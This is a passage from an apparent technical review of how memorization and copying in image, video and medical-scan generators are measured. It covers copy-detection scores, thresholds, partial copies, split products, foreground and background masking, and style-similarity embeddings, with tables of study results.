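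*Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of copying in MedVAR, an autoregressive model trained on 438,905 CT and MRI images. The test checked whether the model's outputs were closer to training images than to similar images held back from training. The model cannot have copied images it never saw, so the held-back images serve as a baseline and no similarity threshold has to be chosen. When the test was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of held-back images, it flagged 1.10 to 1.12 per cent of training images, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

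A few images could still be copies despite this average. The privacy tests used the smallest of the four MedVAR models, which has 322 million parameters. Kowalczuk and colleagues also extracted nothing from the smaller versions of their models, so the result may not hold for the largest MedVAR, which has two billion.

For video, the most detailed measurements come from *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024). Chen, Liu and colleagues took 500 captions from the most repeated clips in WebVid-10M, a public video collection. They compared every frame of each generated video with every frame of the training video, and counted the generated video as a copy if the highest SSCD score was above 0.4.

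| Video model | Prompts | Videos with copied content |
|---|---|---|
| LaVie | WebVid captions | 20.2% |
| ModelScope | WebVid captions | 18.0% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid captions | 3.9% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid captions | 3.8% |
| ModelScope | Webster's prompts | 15.4% |
| RaMViD | None | 45.0% |

The fifth row shows that a video model can copy still images. ModelScope is built on Stable Diffusion and reproduced pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorized from LAION. RaMViD takes no prompts and was trained on UCF-101, a small collection of clips of everyday activities and sports, so its high copying rate resembles that of the generators trained on a few thousand faces.

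The threshold of 0.4 is low, and taking the best of many frame pairs gives unrelated videos more chances to pass. However, Chen and colleagues tested the score against human labels for 1,000 generated videos. The frame-by-frame score agreed with the labels better than an earlier method that compared whole videos, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.92 against 0.81.

### Models with closed corpora

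Nobody outside the company can measure the full copying rate of a generator whose training data is secret. Google's researchers could search Imagen's training data, but they could not publish the memorized images beside the outputs because the data is private.

For Midjourney, outsiders have found only individual copies. Webster's 15 matches for version 4 were with pictures in LAION, but it is unclear whether Midjourney used LAION in that form. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that version 6 appears to have memorized, alongside 74 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ten copies show that a model can copy, but without a denominator they don't give a rate of copying. An output that matches nothing in LAION may still copy a picture from somewhere else.

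A partly private training set causes the same problem on a smaller scale. LaVie was trained on WebVid and 25 million private clips, and the VideoCrafter models also used private data. Their rates in the table cover only the public part of the training data.

Closed products can also refuse prompts. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety evaluation, found that DALL-E models sometimes declined to draw named celebrities, while the open models did not. Since most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion showed recognizable people, refusals could make a product appear to copy less than its underlying model does.

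### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Study | Model | Prompts | Compared with | Match rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 random training captions | 12 million images, under 0.6% of the corpus | SSCD above 0.5 | 1.88% of outputs |
| *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 user prompts | 400 million images, about 40% | SSCD above 0.5 | 1.2% of outputs |
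| Nasr and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most repeated images, 500 outputs each | Corpus of 160 million images | Pixel distance up to 0.15, or by eye | 94 images, or 109 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Imagen | Captions of the 1,000 most repeated images, 500 outputs each | The image behind each caption | Repeated outputs and pixel distance | 23 images |
| Hong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3,000 prompts known to trigger copies | Known memorized images | SSCD above 0.5 | 45.1% of outputs |
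| Kowalczuk and colleagues | VAR-d30 | Parts of 5,000 preselected training images | The original of each image | SSCD of at least 0.75 | 698 images |
| Chen and colleagues | Four text-to-video models | Captions of 500 much-repeated videos | WebVid training videos | Best frame pair above 0.4 on SSCD | 3.8% to 20.2% of videos |

Some of the results count outputs and others count distinct training images. Nasr and colleagues' 109 images can be roughly converted to a rate per output. Each came from a group of 10 to 500 similar outputs, so the groups contain between 1,090 and 54,500 of the 175 million outputs, or 6 to 311 per million. Somepalli and colleagues' rate is 18,800 per million, at least 60 times higher, even though Nasr and colleagues chose captions that favour copying. The difference must come largely from the match rule, since Somepalli and colleagues' threshold, an SSCD score above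 0.5, also picks up partial copies and some look-alikes.

The choice of prompts has a large effect even when the model and the threshold stay the same. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.88 per cent of outputs from random captions scored above 0.5 on SSCD, compared with 45.1 per cent of outputs from Hong and colleagues' known triggers. Neither set of prompts represents what people normally ask for. Somepalli and colleagues note that there is no standard sample of typical captions, and that experienced users often add artists' names and other phrases common in LAION. A company that wants to know how often its customers receive copies would have to test its customers' prompts.

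Choosing prompts from repeated images raises the yield further. Somepalli and colleagues found that a random image in the set they searched occurred 11.6 times on average, while the images that outputs matched with a score above 0.5 occurred 34.1 times. In the 2023 follow-up, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small collections in which some pictures were repeated. Copying generally increased with the number of repeats when the repeats shared a caption, but decreased when their captions differed. A corpus with many copies of a picture under varied captions may therefore produce less copying than the number of duplicates suggests.

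Searching only part of the corpus lowers the measured copying rate by an amount that depends on how many times the copied images appear in the corpus. If a search covers a random fraction *f* of the corpus, and a copied image appears *k* times in the corpus, the chance that the search includes at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Times the picture occurs | Search covers 0.6% | Search covers 40% |
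|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 10 | 6% | 99% |
| 100 | 45% | Almost 100% |

Searching 40 per cent of the training images should therefore find most of the heavily repeated pictures, so dividing 1.2 per cent by 0.4 would overcorrect. Searching 0.6 per cent could miss more than half of even the pictures that occur 100 times. However, the 12 million images were chosen because they scored highest on an automatic rating of attractiveness, rather than at random. Near-duplicates tend to get similar ratings, so the search probably included either most of a picture's copies or few of them.

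The share of the training data searched depends on how researchers count the corpus. Somepalli and colleagues searched 12 million images. They counted the more than two billion images from the model's first stage of training, which makes the share less than 0.6 per cent. Nasr and colleagues put the same model's corpus at 160 million images, which would make the share 7.5 per cent.

A larger search also gives unrelated pictures more chances to pass the threshold. The 2023 follow-up compared each output with 33 times as many images as the first study, which should have raised both true and false matches. Using real prompts and a model with a deduplicated corpus should have lowered true matches. The fall from 1.88 to 1.2 per cent combines these effects, so it doesn't measure how much less Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies.

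Another measure can reverse the ranking of the two models. Webster found far fewer copies from Stable Diffusion 2 than from version 1, but *MMDT* ranks version 2 as the worst for memorization among the models it tested. *MMDT* measures pixel distance and CLIP similarity to training images, and it found much stronger resemblance in concepts than in pixels. CLIP similarity mainly reflects what a picture depicts, so a model can score higher just by following the caption more closely.

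The same SSCD score can mean different things in different collections. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) tested generators of embryo images against their whole training set. Embryo images look alike, so the researchers compared edited copies of real images with the training set and raised the threshold from the 0.6 used in earlier work to 0.85. They checked 50 outputs for each model and setting. Even if none of the 50 were a copy, the true rate could be nearly 6 per cent, three times the rate that Somepalli and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion.

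## Why do whole-image scores miss partial copies and flag look-alikes?

Hamming distance and cosine similarity each compare two whole images with a single number. When a generator copies one object into an otherwise new image, the new parts lower the measured similarity, and the check can miss the copy. When two unrelated images are both mostly blue sky, the sky raises the measured similarity, and the check can flag them as duplicates. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

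*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) attributes missed partial copies to dilution, in which variation outside the copied region outweighs the match inside it. According to *JaRS*, the copied region is often a product in the foreground, the layout of a room or a watermark.

### Two sources, one distance

Somepalli and colleagues explain the difficulty with a geometric argument. Suppose a generated image contains a car copied from one photograph and a tree copied from another, and the two photographs have nothing in common. A good copy detector should place the generated image close to both. But distances between embeddings obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third:

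$$d(\text{car},\text{tree})\le d(\text{generated},\text{car})+d(\text{generated},\text{tree})$$

If both distances on the right are small, the one on the left must be small too, so the detector would have to treat the two unrelated photographs as alike.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. The angles between embeddings also obey the triangle inequality, so if the generated image has a cosine similarity of *s* with each of the two sources, the sources must have a similarity of at least 2*s*² − 1 with each other.

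| Generated image's similarity to each source | Lowest possible similarity between the sources |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.5, which Somepalli and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion, a generated image that combines two unrelated sources can match both. If the embedding keeps unrelated pictures apart, the image can't match both at 0.9. The limit falls as the number of sources grows. If the sources' embeddings are all at right angles to one another, the image can score at most 0.58 with three sources at once and at most 0.5 with four.

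Actual scores are usually lower still, because the source photograph also contains things that the generator did not copy. Suppose an embedding were a plain average over the picture, with unrelated content at right angles, and one sofa filled the same share *p* of the generated image and of the training image. Their cosine similarity would be

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

A sofa filling 30 per cent of both pictures would give a score of only 0.16. It would have to fill half of each picture to reach 0.5, and 63 per cent to reach 0.75. SSCD should do better than this model because it gives strong local responses more weight and is trained on collages, but Pizzi and colleagues still list collages among its limitations. They write that a copy that fills a small part of a larger picture is hard to detect with any single whole-image embedding, and that detecting it may require comparing local details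 instead.

### Comparing embeddings in chunks

Somepalli and colleagues' remedy is the split product. It cuts both embeddings into chunks, multiplies each chunk by its counterpart in the other embedding, and keeps only the highest result:

$$s_{\text{split}}(a,b)=\max_k\ \sum_i a^{(k)}_i\,b^{(k)}_i$$

Here *a*<sup>(k)</sup> is chunk *k* of embedding *a*. Suppose there are two chunks, one for the left half of the picture and one for the right. The generated image has the car on the left and the tree on the right. The first photograph has the same car beside a street, and the second has a lake beside the same tree.

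| Pair | Ordinary cosine similarity | Split product |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image and car photograph | 0.5 | 1 |
| Generated image and tree photograph | 0.5 | 1 |
| Car photograph and tree photograph | 0 | 0 |

The split product gives both sources a perfect score but still rates them as dissimilar to each other, which is possible because it does not obey the triangle inequality.

Somepalli and colleagues applied it to DINO, whose network divides a picture into small squares and computes a vector for each one, and used these vectors as the chunks. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 squares that are 16 pixels wide. Keeping only the highest score from so many comparisons makes accidental matches more likely, since one patch of blank wall may be enough. If an unrelated pair of chunks passed the threshold once in 1,000 comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, about 18 per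 cent of unrelated picture pairs would match.

The method also compares only chunks in the same position, so it may miss an object that the generator has moved. In the comparison of ten models, DINO with the split product did slightly better than SSCD on pasted squares but much worse on cut-out objects placed in new pictures. The researchers had changed the colours, sizes and positions of these cut-outs, so the test does not show which change caused the gap.

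On Stable Diffusion's outputs, the two tools often flagged the same images but found different matches for them. For one picture of a person in a dress, SSCD's ten closest results were all copies of a single training image, in which the outlines of the shoulder and the dress lined up exactly with the output. DINO returned more varied pictures that resembled the output more in content than in pixels. SSCD's results would be better for finding one source picture, though DINO's might be more useful for finding a reused object. The 1.88 per cent copying rate was measured with SSCD alone, so it leaves out any partial copies that only DINO would have found.

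### Scoring the foreground and background

The best-documented partial copies are Webster's template copies, such as a furniture advertisement that reappears with a different carpet. After López Amado and colleagues removed duplicates and mismatched captions from Webster's known cases for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 24 of the remaining 94 were template copies and the other 70 were verbatim.

Di and colleagues replaced the template category with separate scores for foreground and background. They compare pictures with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which works on small patches *m* and *n* from the same place in the two pictures:

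$$\text{SSIM}(m,n)=\frac{(2\mu_m\mu_n+c_1)(2\sigma_{mn}+c_2)}{(\mu_m^2+\mu_n^2+c_1)(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_n^2+c_2)}$$

Here *μ* is a patch's average brightness, *σ*² is its variance, and *σ*<sub>mn</sub> is the covariance, which is high if the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The small constants *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> keep the denominator from getting close to zero. Identical patches score 1. Di and colleagues use a version called MS-SSIM, which repeats part of the comparison on shrunken copies of the pictures.

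Their method, FB-Mem, works in this order:

1. A segmentation program marks the foreground in the generated image and in the training image.
2. FB-Mem compares the two whole pictures. If the score passes the threshold, it records a verbatim copy.
3. Otherwise, it masks everything except the foregrounds and compares those. A score above the threshold indicates a foreground copy.
4. If the foregrounds don't match, it compares the backgrounds in the same way.
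5. If nothing passes, it classes the image as not memorized.

Masking can also create false matches. Two plain patches of equal brightness have no variance, so the SSIM formula gives them a score of 1. If the program blacks out the masked area and includes it in the average, two different small objects can score highly because of the black around them. When the foreground fills no more than 3 per cent of the output, FB-Mem compares the whole output with the training image's foreground. This rule does not apply to an object that fills a tenth of the frame.

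To choose a similarity measure, Di and colleagues generated 1,500 images from 300 prompts known to trigger memorization. They labelled each image by hand as a verbatim copy, a template copy or not memorized, and compared it with 498 known training images. The table gives each measure's AUROC, the chance that a random image from the first group scores higher than one from the second. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

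| Groups to separate | SSIM | MS-SSIM | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies from images that are not memorized | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Template copies from images that are not memorized | 0.886 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Verbatim copies from template copies | 0.922 | 0.884 | 0.875 |

SSCD is nearly perfect at finding copies of either kind but the weakest of the three at telling the two kinds apart. Di and colleagues say a small differing region can mislead it even when the two pictures are otherwise almost identical.

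The test also shows how much a poorly placed threshold can reduce accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, SSCD could have found 99.3 per cent of the template copies. But with thresholds taken from earlier work, 0.7 for verbatim copies and 0.5 for template copies, it classified only 66.1 per cent of images correctly when separating template copies from the rest. SSCD's ranking of the images was excellent, so the thresholds must have been badly placed for them.

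These results probably overstate how well the tools work. The labellers compared each output with at most ten known pictures, which they chose using FB-Mem and SSCD. If both tools missed the source of a copy, the labellers would probably have marked the copy as not memorized, and the miss would have counted as a correct result.

Di and colleagues then used FB-Mem to test methods for making a generator forget its training images, such as switching off the neurons that seem to store them. Most methods removed more than 90 per cent of the verbatim copies, and few background copies remained, but foreground copies persisted. The methods would have scored much higher on a check for verbatim copies alone.

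### One prompt, many training images

Most studies pair each memorized prompt with one training image. Di and colleagues compared every output with all 498 training images and found that many prompts produced matches to several of them. When they generated 20 images per prompt instead of 5, the outputs from a single prompt matched as many as 17 training images.

These prompts often share a subject. Di and colleagues sorted the 500 prompts into 12 groups by their CLIP embeddings, and one group consisted of advertisements for Shaw Floors carpets. Different prompts from that group, run from the same random starting point, gave nearly identical series of pictures in the same order. They conclude that the model memorizes groups of related pictures rather than separate prompt-image pairs.

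The figure of 17 may overstate how many distinct templates the model memorized. FB-Mem assigns each output to the training image with the highest score, and the carpet advertisements differ mainly in the carpet. Twenty outputs showing the same room could match many advertisements because of small differences in texture, even if the model had memorized only one template. Grouping the training images by template before counting would give a better measure.

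Memorization can also override the prompt. One prompt asks for a foyer painted white, and Stable Diffusion produced blue or green walls.

### Locating the copied region inside the model

Some recent methods look for the copied region by examining the generator. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture by removing noise step by step. In a memorized region, it produces almost the same result whatever noise it starts from. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* measures how tightly the model constrains each part of the picture.

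Plain areas distort this measurement too. A white background varies little across similar pictures, so a model will constrain it tightly even without memorizing anything. The method therefore removes the part of the measurement that comes from naturally uniform areas and attributes the rest to memorization.

*JaRS* handles plain areas differently, by measuring how much each value in the model's output changes when the noisy input changes. If a model cleans a plain background by averaging nine neighbouring pixels, each output value depends only weakly on its own pixel, with a weight of 1/9. That could look like memorization, but the nine weights add up to 1. In a memorized region, the model draws the stored picture almost regardless of the input, so the total falls well below 1. *JaRS* uses this total as its measure. A variant called JaRS+ located copied regions more accurately than competing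 methods in eight of ten tests across three versions of Stable Diffusion and one model that takes no prompt.

These methods show which part of an image was probably copied, but not which training image it came from. An investigator still has to search the corpus for the source, and can improve that search by using only the marked region as the query.

### Why unrelated pictures score high

Simple textures can cause false matches, and *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* found that similar styles and cartoon-like images also caused them on SSCD. The paper suggests that SSCD handles some generated images badly because it was trained mostly on photographs.

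Simple pictures also complicate research into what models memorize. The same study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 LAION images and compared each output's SSCD score with the complexity of its closest training image, measured by the spread of brightness values and by JPEG file size. Scores were higher for simpler images, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.29, and the researchers concluded that models tend to memorize simple images. But SSCD also gives high scores to simple pictures that nobody copied, which would produce a correlation in the same direction. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how SSCD scores simple and complex pictures that the model did not train on.

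Photographs of the same landmark can also match, because visitors photograph it from the same few places. Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that SSCD may identify such photographs as copies. Even a true match may matter little for some subjects. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* suggests that developers may accept repeated images of famous paintings and the Eiffel Tower, so it recommends inspecting some groups by hand.

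SSCD's weakness with text and charts may not come only from the edits it trains on. Pizzi and colleagues found it somewhat insensitive to text even when they trained it without edits that add text.

Changing the similarity measure often changes which image ranks closest. Chen and colleagues compared five measures on the same candidates in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion*. LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the images, favoured similar texture and colour. ORB, which matches distinctive points such as corners, favoured rigid shapes, and SSIM mostly followed brightness and contrast. SSCD usually found a plausible nearest neighbour, but its top few candidates had similar scores, which makes a threshold less decisive. The paper's combined embedding is meant to widen the gap between those scores.

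### Distance relative to the neighbours

An investigator can also check whether a match is unusually close for that particular image. Nasr and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, where a fixed pixel threshold had returned mostly skies and landscapes. They also tried SSIM and CLIP distances, but neither reliably identified copies among such small images.

They divided the pixel distance between a generated image *x̂* and a training image *x* by the typical distance to the output's other close neighbours:

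$$\ell(\hat{x},x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)}$$

*S* is the set of the *n* training images closest to the output. Nasr and colleagues used *n* = 50 and *α* = 0.5, and other choices made little difference. With *α* at 0.5, a value below 1 means the match is less than half as far from the output as those 50 neighbours are on average.

A generated sky might be 0.06 from its nearest training image, while its 50 nearest images average 0.07. Dividing the first distance by half the average gives 0.06/0.035, or 1.7. A copied car might be 0.07 from its original, while its 50 nearest images average 0.20, which gives 0.07/0.10, or 0.7. The lower value ranks the car as the better match, even though its raw distance is larger. This measure identified 1,280 copied training images, about 2.5 per cent of CIFAR-10, in roughly a million outputs. Score normalization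 applies the same principle to SSCD similarities, but it subtracts a correction calculated from a separate set of background pictures.

Repeated pictures in the corpus distort both this measure and a match's lead over the runner-up, because the copies become the neighbours. In the example, 24 copies of the car among its 50 nearest images would lower their average distance enough to push the value just above 1. With 50 copies the value would be 2, worse than the sky's. The formula could therefore miss the heavily repeated pictures that models copy most, unless the investigator groups the repeats first.

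### Baselines from real images

A researcher can measure how close real images are to one another instead of calibrating each image. Somepalli and colleagues did this for their face generators. They found the closest training image to each output, did the same for a random set of training images, excluding each image itself, and compared the two sets of scores. If the outputs score higher overall, they are closer to the training data than the training images are to each other.

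The baseline is especially useful where the subject limits variety. For 100 ImageNet categories, Somepalli and colleagues compared the highest score between an output and a training image with the average similarity of the real images in the category, and found a correlation of 0.6. Theatre curtains were among the categories with the highest scores, while sea lions and shopping carts were near the bottom. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of copying for a theatre curtain than for a shopping cart.

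*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* used the same kind of baseline for fine-tuned models. It summarized each model by the 95th percentile of its outputs' SSCD scores, so that the many ordinary outputs would not hide the closest matches. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 LAION images scored 0.638, above the level for the training images themselves, even though none of those images had been deliberately repeated. The model scored much lower before fine-tuning, so the copying must have come from fine-tuning.

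A summary of this kind can miss rare copying. If 1 per cent of the outputs are copies, the 95th percentile falls among the ordinary outputs and hardly changes. An average is even less sensitive. If 100 of 10,000 outputs scored 0.95 instead of 0.35, the average would rise by only 0.006. Baselines for whole sets are better at detecting a general tendency to copy than at finding individual copies.

The choice of real images also affects the baseline. Some of the training faces in Somepalli and colleagues' collection scored above 0.9 with another training face, which indicates repeated pictures. Such repeats raise the baseline and make copying by the generator look more normal. Images held back from training avoid this if researchers have checked them for duplicates of the training images. The MedVAR developers used held-back scans in this way to test their medical image generator.

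### Medical images

Medical scans have both problems. Scans of one organ look broadly alike, which raises the similarity scores between unrelated patients, and the details that identify a patient can be small. Because embryos look so alike, *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* raised its SSCD threshold to 0.85 after scoring edited copies of real images.

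They had 1,000 real embryo images from another year, which they used to measure image quality. Comparing those with the 85,716 training images would have shown how often a real, uncopied embryo image scores above 0.85.

Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) tested similarity measures on brain scans in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*. They trained a generator under conditions meant to make it memorize, including repeated images and a unique caption for each scan. They generated 65,850 pictures from 2,195 real training scans, each a single horizontal slice through the brain. Three experts labelled 8,780 pairs of real and generated scans and agreed almost perfectly. An exact duplicate had to reproduce every anatomical structure, while a near-duplicate could differ in a few places as long as the brain was still recognizable.

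A scheme that sorts pairs with two SSCD thresholds published for ordinary pictures classed about 8,400 of the 8,780 pairs as exact duplicates, when only about 385 were. Choosing new thresholds helped, but SSCD's ranking of the pairs was also part of the problem. The table shows how many exact duplicates each measure finds when its threshold wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other pairs. In the second test, the researchers flipped the images, rotated them slightly or changed their contrast.

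| Measure | Aligned pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Pixel distance | 90.6% | 10.1% |
| SSCD | 54.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 94.3% | 91.2% |

SSCD finds about half of the copied brain images, although it found nearly all of Stable Diffusion's verbatim copies at a stricter false-alarm rate. It was trained to tell photographs apart, and photographs differ from each other far more than brain images do.

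For their own measure, DeepSSIM++, Scardace and colleagues train a network so that the cosine similarity between two embeddings predicts the SSIM the scans would have after alignment. During training they flip, rotate and shift the scans and blur their contrast, so the network learns to give nearly the same score without alignment. For about 200 million pairs, SSIM took 90 minutes on a graphics processor, while DeepSSIM++ took about 5 seconds because it computes each embedding only once.

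The comparison favours DeepSSIM++ because its training and test pairs came from the same 2,195 scans and the same generator, although no pair appeared in both sets. SSCD had also never trained on brain scans. A test on scans from another hospital, with another generator, would show how much of DeepSSIM++'s lead remains.

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also too high for a full audit. At that rate, DeepSSIM++ would find about 360 exact duplicates among the labelled pairs and wrongly flag about 420 other pairs. The full set of real and generated scans forms 144.5 million pairs, so the same rate would produce about 7 million false flags.

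Scardace and colleagues set two thresholds for DeepSSIM++, 0.76 for near-duplicates and 0.92 for exact ones. With these thresholds, it found 69 per cent of the exact duplicates among aligned pairs, and about three-quarters of the pairs it labelled exact were exact duplicates. When the researchers added random errors of about 0.05 to both thresholds, the F1 score averaged over the three categories fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

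They advise choosing new thresholds for each new collection, and doubt that software can choose them by finding natural groups in the scores, because copies and unrelated scans may overlap in a single group, or one category may split into several. People therefore still have to label some pairs from each new collection.

Another approach is to set the threshold using scans held back from training. Dar and colleagues, who study memorization in medical image generators, train an embedding on the generator's own training data and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of similarity between training and validation scans. In Scardace and colleagues' test, this method found less than 2 per cent of the exact duplicates. The threshold was only part of the reason, because even one that let through 5 per cent of the other pairs would have found just 23 per cent of the duplicates. Held-back scans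 can show how often unrelated scans will pass a threshold, but no threshold can separate copies that the embedding places among unrelated scans.

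## Can a distance tell copying from a shared style?

A distance reduces the similarity of two pictures to one number, but pictures can be alike in several ways. Suppose an investigator compares a painting of a harbour with a re-saved JPEG of it, the same painting with a new mountain scene generated in the same painter's style, and two photographers' pictures of one statue. Only the JPEG is a copy. The table marks each result as measured or as expected from how the tool works.

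| Pair | pHash | CLIP | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting and re-saved JPEG | Measured: under 1 bit apart on average | Measured: about 0.97 after mild edits | Expected: close to 1 |
| Painting and new scene in the same manner | Expected: about 32 bits apart | Expected: middling, higher if the subjects are also alike | Expected: low, with some exceptions |
| Two photographs of one statue | Expected: far apart unless the viewpoints nearly coincide | Expected: high | Expected: low, unless the viewpoints nearly coincide |

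pHash discards colour and fine detail, and with them most of what people would call a painter's manner. CLIP learned from captions, which often name a painting's artist, movement or medium, so its embeddings should record some style. Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD to ignore colour changes and push different source pictures apart, so it should score the mountain scene low. But SSCD can overrate generated images with simple textures, as *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* found, so a very plain scene might score higher.

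These tools can usually detect a JPEG copy of an image. None has a score that specifically indicates a different picture in the same style, so an intermediate value could come from a partial copy, a shared style or a shared subject.

### Embeddings trained on style

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues trained an embedding network called Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) to place pictures in the same style close together, whatever they depict (*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, 2024). They define style as the global characteristics that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective.

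To make the training labels, the researchers searched 12 million LAION captions for 5,600 names of artists, media and movements. They dropped names with more than 100,000 hits, which were mostly words like "picture", and then used SSCD to merge near-copies. This left 511,921 images with 3,840 labels.

CSD starts from CLIP and trains on two kinds of matching pairs, pictures that share a label and two edited versions of one picture. The edits include flips and rotations but not blur or colour changes, which would teach the network to ignore style.

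The researchers tested CSD on WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists, by checking whether a picture's nearest neighbour was by the same artist. On DomainNet, they checked whether the neighbour was the same kind of image, such as clip art or a sketch.

| Embedding | Same artist first (WikiArt) | Same kind of image first (DomainNet) |
|---|---|---|
| CSD | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| CLIP | 59.4% | 74.0% |
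| DINO | 46.9% | 72.2% |
| SSCD | 36.0% | 67.6% |
| Chance | 0.09% | 20% |

CLIP finds the right artist almost as often as CSD. With a smaller version of the network, plain CLIP was right 52.2 per cent of the time, and CSD, which trains on both labels and edited versions of images, was right 56.2 per cent of the time. Training on only one of the two did worse than plain CLIP, with 51.8 per cent for labels and 49.1 per cent for edited versions. SSCD scored 36 per cent, which is low, as expected of a copy detector, but still far above chance.

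CSD mostly confused painters from the same movement, such as Monet with Loiseau and Sisley, and Picasso with Braque. In a separate test, 30 people without training looked at a query picture and tried to pick which of four others was by the same artist. Every embedding except SSCD outperformed them.

Using the artist as the label lets subject matter affect the score, because a network can find another Monet by looking for water lilies. When Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a painting in the style of" an artist, CSD's closest match in the training data had that artist's name in its caption 24.5 per cent of the time. When the prompt also specified a woman, a house or a dog, the figure fell to 10.8, 6.4 and 4.9 per cent. The drop may occur because CSD relies on the subject or because the generator imitates a painter less well on an unfamiliar subject, and the test cannot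 distinguish these explanations. As evidence that CSD mainly measures style, the researchers report that artists who scored high when the prompt left the subject open also tended to score high when it specified one.

A high style score also does not rule out copying, because a copy of a painting shares the painter's style. The generator produced a version of Warhol's *Marilyn Diptych* for every simple prompt asking for his style, and a version of *The Kiss* for every one asking for Klimt's.

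### How far to trust a style score

Somepalli and colleagues score a generated image for an artist's style by comparing it with the average embedding of the artist's works. After inspecting images for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 indicates the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates it is present. Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator, scored low on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the researchers later learned that the model's training data reportedly left out his work.

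Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether such scores can identify an artist at all, using 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. For each artist *k*, he computed

$$g_k=w_k-c_k$$

where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the median CSD similarity among the artist's own works and *c*<sub>k</sub> is the highest median similarity between those works and any other artist's. If *g*<sub>k</sub> is negative, some other artist's works are closer to *k*'s than *k*'s are to one another. Isaac Levitan's landscapes have a median similarity of 0.289 among themselves and 0.319 with those of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter, so his gap is −0.030.

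The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists, but the 95 per cent interval lay wholly below zero for only three, so the evidence is weak for most of the 20 individually. The overall rate was stable when Frochte resampled the works, though it depends on how many artists the collection includes.

Levitan's figures also cast doubt on the 0.5 threshold. If the average similarity among his works is close to the median, a genuine Levitan compared with the average embedding of 19 others, scaled to length 1, would score about 0.289/√(0.289 + 0.711/19), or 0.51, and so would barely pass.

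Technique and subject both affect the score. Pairs of works by the same artist averaged 0.496 when they shared a technique and 0.366 when they didn't. When Frochte restricted WikiArt to portraits, the number of artists with a negative gap rose from 10 to 17 out of 99, which suggests that CSD had been distinguishing some painters partly by subject.

The same problem affects generated images. For four artists with a positive gap, 88 of 95 images scored highest against the intended artist, compared with 1 of 92 for four artists with a negative gap. Frochte reduced the errors by subtracting each picture's typical similarity to its nearest neighbours, much as score normalization does for SSCD. When he compared each work with an artist's whole set of works, this correction cut the number of negative gaps from 12 to 4. Most of the remaining cases were artists from one tradition.

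CSD performed modestly in other tests. *MegaStyle* (2026) built a benchmark that pairs each of 2,400 styles with 32 different subjects, so that subject matter gives little help in matching styles. CSD's nearest neighbour had the right style 45.6 per cent of the time. *World Editing* (2026) collected human judgements of whether textures made by AI agents matched a video game's art style. CSD ranked a matching texture above a non-matching one 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

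People also disagree about style, which limits how well any score can match their judgments. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (Deng, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports 34,608 votes on which of two images better captured a reference style or content. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.55 for style and 0.66 for content when both images imitated the same painting with the same content. Agreement on style fell to 0.39 when the images came from different paintings and subjects.

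### Grading replication from 0 to 5

Another approach is to ask people how much of one picture reappears in another, and train a network to predict their answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, matched users' prompts to similar LAION image titles, ran the 40,000 best-matching prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5, and paired each output with the image whose title matched its prompt. Ten trained labellers rated the pairs from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication).

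| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 15.9% | 15.9% | 18.1% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 6.9% |

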